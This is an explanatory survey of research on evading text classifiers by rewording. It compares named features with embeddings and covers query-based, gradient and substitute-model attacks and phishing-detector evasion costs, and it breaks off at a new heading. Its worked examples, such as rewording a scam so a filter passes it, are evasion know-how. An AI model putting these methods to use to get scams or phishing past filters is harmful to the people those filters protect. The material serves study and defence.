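# Named features and anonymous embeddings: which text classifiers are easier to evade by rewording

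## Named features, embeddings and rewording

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, abusive and acceptable comments, or human-written and AI-generated text. Some classifiers affect people directly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) lists student essays, peer reviews and job applications among the texts that organisations now screen for AI authorship.

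People who expect a classifier to flag their text can try rewording it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces research on this to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave it readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards.

Text classifiers can base their decisions on named features or embeddings. A *named feature* is a measured property of a text that a person can understand and check, such as average sentence length or the presence of a threat. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, and the individual numbers have no assigned meaning. Because named features are readable, it seems natural to suspect that they make a classifier easier to evade by rewording. This matters because the same readability lets a wrongly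 accused student find out what counted against them.

### One message, two classifiers

Take a short scam message: "We locked your account. Send $50 in gift cards today or we will delete your files." Suppose a classifier measures three things about it: the average number of words per sentence, whether the text asks for money (1 for yes, 0 for no), and whether it contains a threat (likewise). These three make up its *named feature basis*, the full set of named features from which it computes its decision. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With weights invented for the purpose:

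score = −2.0 − 0.1 × (words per sentence) + 1.5 × (asks for money) + 2.0 × (contains a threat)

The message has 16 words in two sentences, so the average is 8, and both yes/no answers are 1. The score is −2.0 − 0.8 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 0.7. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns this into a confidence of 0.67, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier flags the message. Anyone can see from the terms that the request and the threat raised the score and the sentence length lowered it a little.

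The sender could reword the message as "We locked your account, and unless you send $50 in gift cards today we will delete your files." This keeps the request and the threat, but the text is now one sentence of 18 words. The score falls to −0.3 and the confidence to 0.43, so the message gets through.

The same kind of classifier can run on an embedding. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 language model that many of the experiments in this field attack, represents a text as 768 numbers. If there were only three, and they were 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2 for the original message, then weights of 1.0, −2.0 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.4 would again give a score of 0.7, and the classifier would flag the message. The second number contributed most to that score, but nobody can say what it represents. Nobody can predict by reading how joining the two sentences will change it either, because a rewording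 generally shifts all the numbers at once. An *embedding classifier* is any classifier that works this way, including a neural network that its makers have fine-tuned (trained further) for the task.

Operators accept this because embeddings often improve accuracy. *Emb-GAM* (Singh and Gao, 2022) compared a linear classifier on BERT embeddings with one on counts of words and short phrases. The embeddings gave 92.8% accuracy against 85.0% on sentences from financial news, and 81.6% against 75.0% on film reviews. They did not improve accuracy on hateful tweets (72.6% against 73.5%), probably because single words are enough to classify most of those tweets.

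Emb-GAM is also a borderline case. It embeds each phrase separately and adds up the embeddings before applying the weights, so each phrase contributes one number to the score. The finished model is equivalent to a dictionary that lists this number for each phrase, with a strongly negative one for "not very". The numbers come from embeddings, but the features are named because a reader can check whether each phrase occurs in the text.

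### Three kinds of named feature

Named features differ greatly in how they respond when someone rewords a text. One way to compare them is to ask how much of the feature basis could change under a perfect paraphrase, which may alter every word and construction but leaves the message exactly the same.

Surface measures, such as readability scores, word frequencies, sentence length and punctuation, all depend on wording, so in principle a paraphrase can change any of them, as the joined sentence did above. Gram2vec, a typical collection that Dugan and colleagues use as a point of comparison, has over 930 of these measures, including counts of function words, parts of speech, emojis and transition words.

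Properties of the message are another matter. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, represent each text by its answers to a long list of yes/no questions. "A study shows that exercise is good for health" becomes [1, 0, 1] for the questions whether it is about health, whether it is about politics and whether it describes research. No faithful paraphrase can change those answers, because a text with different answers has a different message. The same goes for "asks for money" and "contains a threat". (A list of questions can still let surface measures in by the back door. One of the example questions is whether the sentence is a command, and "Send $50" is a command where "we need $50 from you" is not.)

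A feature's name fixes what it is supposed to measure, but a program still has to measure it. In the system of Oda and colleagues, a small trained model answers each question, using an ordinary embedding of the text as input. A perfect paraphrase therefore doesn't change the true answer to "does this contain a threat?", but it may change the computed one. Computed answers can be odd even without an attacker. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024), which describes the method Oda and colleagues build on, gives an example in which the language model answers yes when asked whether the sentence "Apple is a technology company" is about AI.

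The remaining kind of named feature comes from a neural network and is named afterwards. Dugan and colleagues apply a sparse autoencoder to a network's internal activity. This second network re-expresses the activity as many features, few of them active at once. A language model looks at texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of at most 20 words. To test the description, the language model uses it alone to predict how strongly the feature responds to each of 50 other texts. The researchers discard features whose descriptions predict poorly and use the rest as inputs to a linear classifier.

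How much a paraphrase can change these features depends on the individual description. In their detector for AI-written peer reviews, one influential feature is the word "thorough", which can be removed by substituting a synonym. Another is double colons after bolded headings, which occurred in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 AI ones, and which anyone could delete without changing a word. A third is questions asking the authors for more information or clarification, which a faithful rewording would keep because they are part of the review's content. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues also found that roughly half the descriptions were too broad to some degree, covering cases in which the feature was not active.

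Relying on message properties may be sensible for detecting scams, since a scam has to ask for something. It helps much less with detecting AI authorship, because a person and a language model can make the same points about the same paper. When a category concerns how a text was produced, most of the usable evidence is likely to be in the wording, which a paraphrase changes.

### Understandable and published

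People often call a model "transparent" to mean either that they can understand it or that its details are public. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, similarly says that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because it is proprietary. A model can be either of these without being the other.

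The scam classifier above is as understandable as a classifier can be, yet its operator could keep every detail of it secret, while anyone can download BERT's 110 million parameters and still not learn how it works by reading them. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program whose scores US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, and the company that owns the formula has not published it, which is a separate issue from its complexity. Rudin compares COMPAS with three published, understandable rules that predict rearrest equally well from only a person's age and number of past crimes.

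*Feature disclosure* means telling outsiders which features a classifier uses, with or without their weights. The operator decides whether to do this after building the classifier. An argument that named features help evaders may actually be about disclosure, so the evidence has to separate the effect of using named features from the effect of disclosing them.

Widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP explain an opaque classifier's decision afterwards by assigning each word a share of the credit. Dugan and colleagues object that these scores leave out why a word counted. Rudin's more basic objection is that the explanation is a second model imitating the first, and it cannot be completely faithful, because then the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Even if the two always agreed, they might use different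 features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS could have produced those scores without using race.

Sparse autoencoders can be used to inspect an existing classifier or to supply the features from which a classifier makes its decision. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use them to inspect a classifier of news topics, and one of the features they list responds to sports statistics. That classifier does not use the listed features to make its decision. The system of Dugan and colleagues does, so its feature list explains how the decision follows from the features, although an opaque network still computes the features themselves.

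### Evasion and what the attacker knows

*Evasion* means changing an input so that a classifier no longer flags it. The attacker doesn't alter the classifier, unlike in attacks that tamper with the training data. Two kinds of rewording can cause evasion. A *plain paraphrase* keeps the message and uses no information about the classifier. For example, someone might rewrite an email to sound friendlier and happen to get it past a filter. An *adversarial paraphrase* also keeps the message, but the writer chooses it to change the classifier's decision.

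How well an attacker can choose a rewording depends on what they know about the classifier. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the common labels white-box for full knowledge, black-box for minimal or no knowledge, and gray-box for anything in between. It notes that gray-box attackers are often assumed to know the features. Most rewording experiments fall into four situations, and the scam message shows how they differ.

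An attacker with no inside information can't be sure that rewording will work, but can still make an informed guess. As Biggio and Roli point out, everyone knows what the classifier is for, and therefore roughly what data its makers trained it on and what sort of change might matter. A scammer, for example, can guess that a scam filter responds to requests for money.

An attacker who has the feature names knows that sentence length matters, which is much more than they could learn from an anonymous embedding. But the attacker can't tell from the names alone whether to make the sentences longer or shorter.

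An attacker with *score access* can submit texts and see the classifier's confidence, but not its inner workings. They can submit one version, see 0.67, try another, see 0.43, and stop, without needing to know that sentence length affects the score. NIST's broader term, query access, also covers systems that return only the verdict, which gives the attacker less information to guide the rewording.

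An attacker who has the full model can calculate how to evade it. The two yes/no features add 3.5 to the score and the constant subtracts 2.0, so any version that averages more than 15 words per sentence gets through.

Knowing the feature names without the scores helps an attacker in a different way from knowing the scores without the names, so these situations cannot be ranked in a single order. An experiment that gives the attacker both names and scores cannot show how much the names alone helped.

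### Whether the meaning survived

If the scammer sends "We locked your account. Please get in touch about your files", the classifier may well let it pass, but this shouldn't count as evasion by rewording because the message has lost the request and the threat. A surprising share of the published successes have this problem.

Early work limited the amount of change as a stand-in for preserving meaning. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) gives the example of a spammer who can alter only so many words before the message loses its sense. But a limit on the number of changed words doesn't reliably preserve meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a bad review that became a good one when the attack program changed one word, replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

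Later attacks check similarity by computer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the classification changes, and required the new text's embedding to stay close to the original's. The researchers also wanted people to give the new text the same label, find its meaning unchanged and find it fluent, which the computer could not check.

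*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of whether programs that reword text to fool classifiers preserve its meaning. Morris and colleagues distinguish four requirements for an altered text: it should keep the original meaning, be grammatical, stay close to the original letter by letter, and not look tampered with. To test the first, they had judges rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes had preserved the meaning, and required an average of 4 ("agree"). They argue against asking judges how "similar" two texts are, because sentences that differ in one decisive word look very similar. TextFooler's output averaged 3.28 and an older program's averaged 2.70. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

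They then added a grammar checker and tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds until judges roughly agreed, on average, that the rewordings kept the original meaning. Across five datasets, the share of successful attacks fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. This drop doesn't establish that the classifiers are robust, because a strict threshold on an automatic score also rejects some good rewordings, and a program that can only swap single words never tries joining sentences, the change that got the scam message through.

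Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran the largest check of this sort. They showed 378 people a mix of untouched film and service reviews and reviews altered by nine word-swapping programs, and asked whether each was positive or negative. People answered correctly for 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the untouched ones, so the attacks lowered accuracy by about 17 points and ordinary disagreement accounts for the remaining errors. For two of the programs, people were right only 55.4% of the time, which is close to chance, while for four others the difference from untouched text was not statistically significant. Participants also recognised 60.3% of the altered reviews as the work of a computer.

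*TCAB* notes that keeping the label is a weaker test than keeping the meaning. For example, a review can stay negative but complain about something else. Occasionally, a rewording keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would do this.

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) found, in a small comparison, that training a paraphrasing model to fool a classifier made it less likely to keep a text's true label. Before this training, the model kept the label in every text that the judges saw but rarely fooled the classifier. Afterwards, it fooled the classifier far more often and kept the label in 59% of cases, compared with 50% for a rival attack. Such percentages can be compared only within one study, because judges,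 instructions and datasets differ so much between papers.

### Counting successes and false alarms

Suppose a classifier gives five scam messages confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.30, and five innocent ones 0.65, 0.45, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. It flags everything above 0.5, so it gets four scams and four innocent messages right. The scammers then reword the four scams it caught, and three get through, including the one at 0.67, which drops to 0.43.

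| Measure | What it counts | Here |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of innocent texts that the classifier wrongly flags | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| AUC | Share of scam–innocent pairs in which the scam has the higher confidence | 22 of 25, or 0.88 |
| Attack success rate | Share of correctly classified texts whose classification the attack changes | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Accuracy after attack | Share of all texts that the classifier still gets right | 5 of 10, or 50% |

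AUC, or "area under the curve", is 1.0 when the classifier ranks every scam above every innocent text, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. The attack success rate here counts only scams, since innocent senders have no reason to evade the classifier. Many experiments include attacks on texts of every category, which makes accuracy after attack much lower. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the guide to the open-source attack library TextAttack, gives an example in which a classifier got 157 of 200 film reviews right and an attack changed 128 of those predictions. The attack success rate was 81.5% (128 of 157), and accuracy after attack was 14.5% (29 of 200).

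None of these figures accounts for whether the rewording preserved the text's meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) therefore reports a second success rate, which counts only texts that human readers judge to have kept their meaning. If readers rejected one of the three rewordings above, the rate would fall from 75% to 50%.

AUC also has a weakness, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones no operator would choose. In tests by Dugan and colleagues, a classifier using gram2vec's surface measures reached an AUC of 0.82 on texts like those in its training data. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human texts, it caught 36% of the AI-written ones, while a fine-tuned network caught 99%. On a separate collection of texts, the network caught 75% and a classifier using well-described sparse autoencoder features caught 84%, so using named features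 does not necessarily make a classifier weaker.

Comparing how easily rewording evades two classifiers also has to be done at a fixed false positive rate, because any operator can make evasion harder by lowering the threshold. With a threshold of 0.42 instead of 0.5, the example classifier would catch the reworded scam message, but it would also flag two of the five innocent senders instead of one.

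## The argument that names help the attacker

The suspicion that named features make a classifier easier to evade rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The attacker can learn which features the classifier uses.
2. Someone who knows a feature's name knows what to edit.
3. The edit can keep the message.
4. An attacker gets no comparable guidance from an embedding.

If these premises hold, rewording should get past a classifier with named features more easily than past an equally accurate embedding classifier. Each is true in some situations, but the one about embeddings is the most doubtful because attackers have found other sources of guidance.

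### Learning the names

Feature names are hard to keep secret when the classifier runs on other people's computers. Google built a phishing filter into Chrome and stored the names of its 1,009 features only in scrambled form. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, Liang, Su and colleagues recovered 815 of the names, along with the weights. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all of them got past the filter. Because they also had the weights, this doesn't show how much the names alone would have helped.

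Some operators publish the names of their features. PDFrate, an online service that scores PDF files for malicious code, used 202 features. Šrndić and Laskov note in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* that PDFrate's makers had described 135 of them in a technical report.

Attackers can also guess, because they always know something about the features. In Biggio and Roli's examples, someone attacking a malware detector that watches programs run has to know that adding code that never executes won't help, and someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels. Similarly, anyone attacking a text classifier knows that its input is words, even if the classifier uses an embedding.

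An operator can still keep the features secret by running the classifier on its own server and not disclosing them. Game theorists have studied when such secrecy helps. A defender of the argument can reply that operators often choose named features so that they can explain decisions. If a university tells accused students which features counted against them, other students will soon know most of the features.

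### Getting from a name to an edit

An attacker who knows that a feature matters may still be unable to change it at will. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The attacker may be able to calculate feature values that would evade the classifier, but there may be no real object with those values, or no obvious way to produce one. An edit aimed at one feature also usually changes others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call *side-effect features*.

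Changing one of PDFrate's features can change others. For example, changing the number of lower-case letters in the author's name also changes the length of the name and the size of the file. The file size then affects features that record how far into the file its forms appear. Rewording text has similar side effects. Joining two sentences raises the average sentence length, but it also removes a full stop and a capital letter and usually adds a conjunction. In a classifier with hundreds of surface measures, some of these side effects may push the score back up.

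Defenders of the argument reply that partial control is often enough. Šrndić and Laskov could set only about a sixth of PDFrate's features freely, and could increase but not decrease another sixth. Even so, they lowered the median score of 100 malicious files from almost 100% to about 33%. When they also knew the type of classifier and had its training data, the median fell only a little further, to about 28%.

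This is good evidence that knowing the features helps an attacker, but it may overstate how much names help with rewording. Besides the feature list, the attacks used other PDF files, either as harmless examples to imitate or as training data for a model of PDFrate. They also inserted content that PDF viewers ignore, whereas a reader would see any words added to a plain message.

An attacker can't change some features, such as a scam's request for money, and still send the same message. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, allow for this by giving each feature its own penalty for being changed, which is infinite for a feature that the attacker must leave alone. A defender of the argument can reply that the attacker needs to change only one feature, if it is easy to change and has enough influence, as with sentence length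 in the scam message.

### The same classifier without names

We can test what the names themselves contribute by removing them from a classifier and changing nothing else. Suppose a classifier measures the number of exclamation marks per sentence in an email and the share of sentences that contain a word in capitals. It multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 4, adds the results, and flags any email that scores above 4.

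For example, an email might have four sentences that all end in an exclamation mark, two of which contain a word in capitals. Its feature values are then (1, 0.5), and its score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5, which is 1 above the threshold.

If we plot the two features on graph paper, every email is a point and the boundary between flagged and unflagged emails is a straight line. Now rotate the axes until the first one is at right angles to that line. The new coordinates are mixtures of the old ones:

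new first number = 0.6 × (exclamation marks) + 0.8 × (capitals)

new second number = −0.8 × (exclamation marks) + 0.6 × (capitals)

The email's values become (1, −0.5), and the weights change from (3, 4) to (5, 0). The score is still 5 × 1 + 0 × (−0.5) = 5. Every email keeps its score in this way, so the rotated classifier flags the same texts as the original.

The email is also equally close to the boundary in both versions. The shortest distance to the boundary is the excess score divided by the length of the weight vector, a standard formula that Nelson and colleagues prove in a more general form. This distance is 1/√(3² + 4²) = 0.2 with the original axes and 1/√(5² + 0²) = 0.2 with the rotated ones. The names therefore don't affect where the boundary is or how much an email has to change to cross it.

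The names let an attacker work out which edits change which coordinates. An attacker who has them can see that lowering the second feature by 0.25 takes 4 × 0.25 = 1 off the score, and that changing the capitalised word in one of the sentences to lower case would do this. With the rotated version, the attacker knows that the first number must fall by 0.2 but not how to edit the email to achieve that. The same lower-case edit would work, since it changes the values from (1, −0.5) to (0.8, −0.65), but the attacker cannot infer this from the numbers.

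(The edit moves the email by 0.25 because the 0.2 route requires lowering exclamation marks by 0.12 and capitals by 0.16. No email of four sentences can do that, since both features change in steps of a quarter. The inverse feature-mapping problem turns up even in an example this small.)

The rotation in this example neither loses nor adds information, so anyone can undo it, but a real embedding from a language model contains different information from a list of named features. It reflects word order, topic and tone in ways that no list covers, and it may leave out exact counts that a list would include. A classifier that uses embeddings therefore flags different texts from one that uses named features, and either could be the one that takes less rewording to evade. If an experiment finds that one is easier to evade, the cause may be what it measures rather than whether the measurements have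 names.

The example also suggests a weakness in the claim that embeddings give no guidance. An attacker who can compute the rotated numbers can try the lower-case edit and watch the first number fall. Anyone can run the same kind of test on a published model such as BERT. Without names, the attacker can still learn by trial and error which edits change which numbers.

### Guidance from scores

Šrndić and Laskov considered only attackers who know the features, because they knew of no technique for attackers who don't. Access to the classifier's scores has since turned out to be a good substitute for knowing the features. In the example above, any email gets the same score from both versions of the classifier. An attacker who only submits emails and reads scores can't tell which version they face, so the names make no difference to what that attacker can achieve.

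TextFooler, the word-swapping program of Jin and colleagues, finds the words that matter most by submitting the text repeatedly with a different word removed each time and measuring how much the classifier's confidence drops. This shows how each word affects the score without any feature names.

Jin and colleagues also measured how much ranking words by importance helps the attack. In a control experiment, they had TextFooler replace the same share of words but choose them at random. BERT's accuracy on single sentences from film reviews fell from 86.0% to 68.3% with random choice and to 11.5% with the ranking. On news topics, it fell from 94.2% to 80.8% and 12.5%, respectively. Most of the drop therefore came from knowing which words to change. Morris and colleagues found that many of TextFooler's rewordings didn't keep the meaning, so these figures are better evidence of how much the ranking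 helps than of how often paraphrases fool the classifier.

An attacker who has the whole model can use its *gradient*, which describes how the score would change if each feature changed slightly. Pierazzi and colleagues explain that if the step from input to features is smooth enough, the attacker can trace the gradient back through it to see which parts of the input to change. But the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is an abrupt one.

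*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of choosing word swaps to attack a small neural network, with at most 20% of the words changed. The table gives the attack success rates.

| How the attack chose its swaps | Fake news | Spam | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the gradient alone | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
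| By trying swaps and comparing scores | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| By the gradient to pick words, then scores to pick swaps | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

Scores were a better guide than the gradient, and the two together were better still. Finding the best combination of swaps is intractable in general, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. An attacker can still do well by choosing greedily, one improvement at a time. Lei and colleagues proved that for two simplified kinds of network, a greedy attacker achieves at least 63% of the best possible result, because each further swap adds less than it would have earlier.

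They then let the attack reword whole sentences before swapping words. Accuracy on two kinds of network fell from 93.1–99.7% to 16.5–48.6%. Five readers checked a small sample of the altered texts and correctly labelled all the Yelp reviews, 80% of the emails and half of the news articles. Half is no better than guessing, although fake news may be hard to recognise even when it hasn't been altered.

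### Learning to evade from verdicts

Attackers can work without the classifier's scores. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an attacker who can submit messages to a linear classifier and learns only whether it flags them. The attacker starts with one flagged message and one unflagged message, and knows the penalty for changing each feature. The attacker then tries to find an unflagged version of the intended message with a total penalty close to the lowest possible.

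When the features can take any value, the attacker changes the flagged message's features one at a time to match the unflagged message, until the verdict flips. The flip proves that the last feature changed has some weight. The attacker then finds a point next to the boundary by repeated halving, moves a known distance away from it, and pushes each of the other features until the verdict flips again. Features that need a shorter push have a larger weight. In the email example, exclamation marks have to rise by 1/3 and capitals by 1/4 to reach the threshold from a point that scores 1 below it, so their weights are in the ratio 3 to 4.

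The attacker then needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. That is capitals if both features cost the same to change, and exclamation marks if capitals cost twice as much. Lowd and Meek proved that this procedure can get as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes, and that the number of queries grows only moderately (polynomially) with the number of features.

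Features that are either present or absent, such as individual words, are harder for the attacker. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can evade the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without knowing which words can affect the verdict. The attacker starts from an unflagged message and repeatedly undoes a difference from the intended message, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the result stays unflagged.

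Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages using almost 290,000 features. The simulated attacker worked only from a list of ordinary English words. The table gives medians over the runs in which the attacker found at least one word that affected the verdict. It found no such word in 16.3% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% of runs against the maximum entropy filter.

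| Words the attacker could use | Naive Bayes: changes | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: changes | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 at random | 31 | 23,000 | 12 | 9,000 |

Over half the time, the result required at most 17% more change than the minimum needed for evasion. However, the changes included adding unrelated words, as in older spam evasion, so they wouldn't count as paraphrase.

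The theorems assume that the attacker knows the features and can set them as desired, which Lowd and Meek acknowledge is an idealisation. Under that assumption, an attacker who has the names doesn't need the weights. The theorems don't carry over directly to an embedding, since nobody can set its second number to 0.3 without changing the others. But the spam experiment suggests that an attacker could get around this by changing words, which every text classifier takes as input. The attacker in that experiment worked with words that anyone could have guessed, which made up less than a tenth of the filter's features.

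Nelson and colleagues later showed that the attacker doesn't need to work out the filter's weights and can search directly for a small change that gets past it. When the size of a change is measured by adding up a penalty for each feature altered, their method needs at most L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1)W queries, where W is the number of directions in which the attacker can move and L is the number of halvings needed to locate the boundary precisely enough. With 100 features that can each go up or down, and nine halvings, the limit is 9 + 7 × 200 = 1,409 queries.

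They also proved a lower limit on the number of queries for the wider family of classifiers they studied. With 100 features, no method can guarantee finding an evasion close to the smallest possible change in fewer than 101 queries. Both figures are for an attacker who can submit any combination of feature values, whereas a real spammer has to submit actual emails.

### Practising on a substitute

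An attacker who can't query the real classifier many times can train a *substitute model* to imitate it and practise on that. The attack *transfers* if a text that evades the substitute also evades the original.

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* tests attacks on PDF malware detectors whose features were counts of about 100 keywords. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector almost always evaded it after adding five to ten keywords. The attacker added the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached a cap, then moved on to the next. An attacker who had only a substitute detector, trained on 100 files labelled by the real one, succeeded only slightly less often.

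The substitute measured the same keywords as the original because the researchers assumed the attacker knew them. Knowing the names is an advantage here, and attacks seem to transfer much less well between text classifiers that represent words differently. Jin and colleagues tested networks on film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a different network. BERT correctly classified 87.9% and 90.2% of the reviews altered to fool two older networks, only slightly worse than its 90.9% on unaltered reviews. The older networks correctly classified between 74.9% and 85.1% of the reviews altered to fool a different network.

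The comparison isn't quite fair, because TextFooler stops as soon as the classifier's label changes. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* notes that a small adjustment to the classifier can easily catch texts that barely cross the decision boundary, and recommends aiming for texts that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Attackers may also use the same representation as the target without having names for its features. If an operator builds a classifier on BERT's embeddings, an attacker can build a substitute classifier on the same embeddings.

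In the PDF experiment, neural networks that used the same named keywords as the linear detector were much harder to evade, until the attack also steered towards typical harmless files. Some of the linear detector's weakness therefore came from its being linear. Classifiers with named features are often linear because that makes them easy to read, so someone comparing them with embedding classifiers could easily blame the names for a weakness caused by linearity.

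### When queries are limited

To alter text that BERT had classified, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for a 20-word review sentence, 1,134 for a 215-word review and 4,403 for an 885-word news article. A limit of ten queries a day can make this sort of attack impractical, but it does much less to stop someone who knows that the classifier counts capital letters, because they can make a sensible edit without querying it.

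Names probably help an attacker more when the attacker has fewer queries. With thousands of queries, the attacker can find out which words matter even without names, but with only a few, a list of names narrows down what to try. The spam experiment gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Cutting the attacker's list from 23,000 words to the 1,000 most common reduced the median number of queries against the naive Bayes filter by a factor of ten, though the attacker had to change 11 more words. Random words did about as well as common ones, so most of the reduction probably came from having a shorter list.

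Limits on queries therefore favour embedding classifiers, if the operator can enforce them. Google couldn't have enforced a limit on the Chrome filter, because it ran on the user's own computer. A limit also fails if the attacker can get a good substitute for the classifier.

### What experiments should find

If the argument is right, people who receive the feature names should evade a classifier more often than people who don't. Both groups must attack the same classifier, since otherwise the result could reflect what the features measure. They must also keep the message and have no access to scores. A third group should receive a plausible list of features that the classifier doesn't use. If the false list helps as much as the true one, the benefit comes from being prompted to edit more rather than from the names.

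The advantage should shrink as attackers get more queries, and it should nearly disappear with unlimited access to scores. If it stays large, names must help in some way the argument leaves out, perhaps by suggesting edits that a word-swapping program would never try.

Names should also help more with surface measures than with properties of the message, which the attacker has to keep.

Paraphrasing without guidance can test this argument. Some human writers have evaded classifiers without any guidance, and the names can't explain their success. If unguided paraphrases evade a classifier with named features more often than they evade an embedding classifier with the same false positive rate, the difference must come from what the two classifiers measure or how they combine those measurements, and keeping the names secret wouldn't remove it.

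## The cost of changing a feature while keeping the message

A scammer can't drop the request for money, but can change sentence length without losing anything. How easy a classifier is to evade may therefore depend more on what an attacker has to give up to change its features than on whether those features have names.

*Manipulation cost* is the effort or loss of message that an attacker accepts in order to change a feature. Lowd and Meek gave it a simple formula:

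cost = a₁ × |change in feature 1| + a₂ × |change in feature 2| + …

Each *a* measures how hard it is to change that feature by one unit. The formula doesn't include feature names, and removing them doesn't move the boundary the attacker has to cross, as the rotation example showed.

Some designers consider how hard a feature will be to change while keeping the message. *Know Your Phish* (Marchal, Saari and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real site to steal passwords. A phisher can write anything in the page's text, its title and most of its web address, but must control the registered domain, so a fake Amazon page can't be at amazon.co.uk. Of the detector's 212 features, 66 measure how well the words in one part of the page match those in another, such as the title and the registered domain. Rewriting the text alone may not fix such a mismatch.

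### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, assigned costs to changing features and calculated the lowest-cost way to evade each classifier. They used a public dataset of 11,055 websites, including 4,898 phishing sites. Each site has 30 named features, each scored −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate).

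The simulated attacker could only move features towards +1. Each step cost 1 for surface features, such as where the page's links lead, and 3 for features such as how long the domain is registered for. It cost 4 for infrastructure features, such as the domain's age and the site's traffic. A cost of 1 represents a change the attacker can make within a day, and a cost of 4 represents one that takes weeks. Allagan and colleagues chose this scale because earlier research found that the median phishing campaign lasts less than 21 hours.

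They trained four types of classifier: logistic regression (the linear kind in the scam example), random forests, and two versions of boosted trees. The last three all combine many decision trees. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. They then took 300 phishing sites that all four classifiers had caught and searched for each site's *minimal evasion cost*, the lowest total cost of changes that get it past the classifier. The search tries altered versions in order of increasing cost, so the first one that passes has the lowest cost.

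The median minimal evasion cost was 2 for every type of classifier. Three low-cost features accounted for 78% to 98% of the edits, depending on the classifier and the costs assigned to edits: where the page's links lead, the state of its security certificate, and where its forms send data.

Allagan and colleagues repeated the search with smaller sets of features and with stricter rules that prevented the attacker from making infrastructure look fully legitimate.

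| Features the classifier used | Median cost | Sites that could not evade |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 2 | None |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | 2 | None |
| The same 8, stricter rules | 2 | 17–19% for tree-based classifiers, none for logistic regression |
| 7 surface features | 1 | None |

The set of eight favours features that are hard to change, but it includes the security certificate, which a phisher can get for free in a day. For at least 97% of the sites, the easiest way to evade detection started with the certificate. Under the stricter rules, some sites couldn't evade the tree-based classifiers. These were mainly sites whose certificate already looked legitimate, so the attacker had no easy feature left to improve.

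The costs are the researchers' own estimates, so a median cost of 2 means little by itself. Their order seems to matter more. When the researchers doubled the cost of surface features for one of the classifiers, the median doubled to 4, but the top three features stayed the same. Doubling or halving the cost of infrastructure features had no effect, because attackers hardly ever changed them.

The classifiers also agree less closely than they appear to. Costs are measured in whole units, which can hide small differences. For the middle half of sites, the cost of disguise was 1 to 2 against logistic regression and 2 to 3 against random forests. Still, the most accurate classifier was not much harder to evade than the least accurate.

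The study does not directly measure how much feature names help an attacker, since the attacker always knew the features and none of the classifiers used an embedding. The search edited lists of feature values rather than real pages, so it did not account for the side effects of changing a page. The collection dates from 2015, so it lacks many of the signals that detectors use today.

### The cost floor

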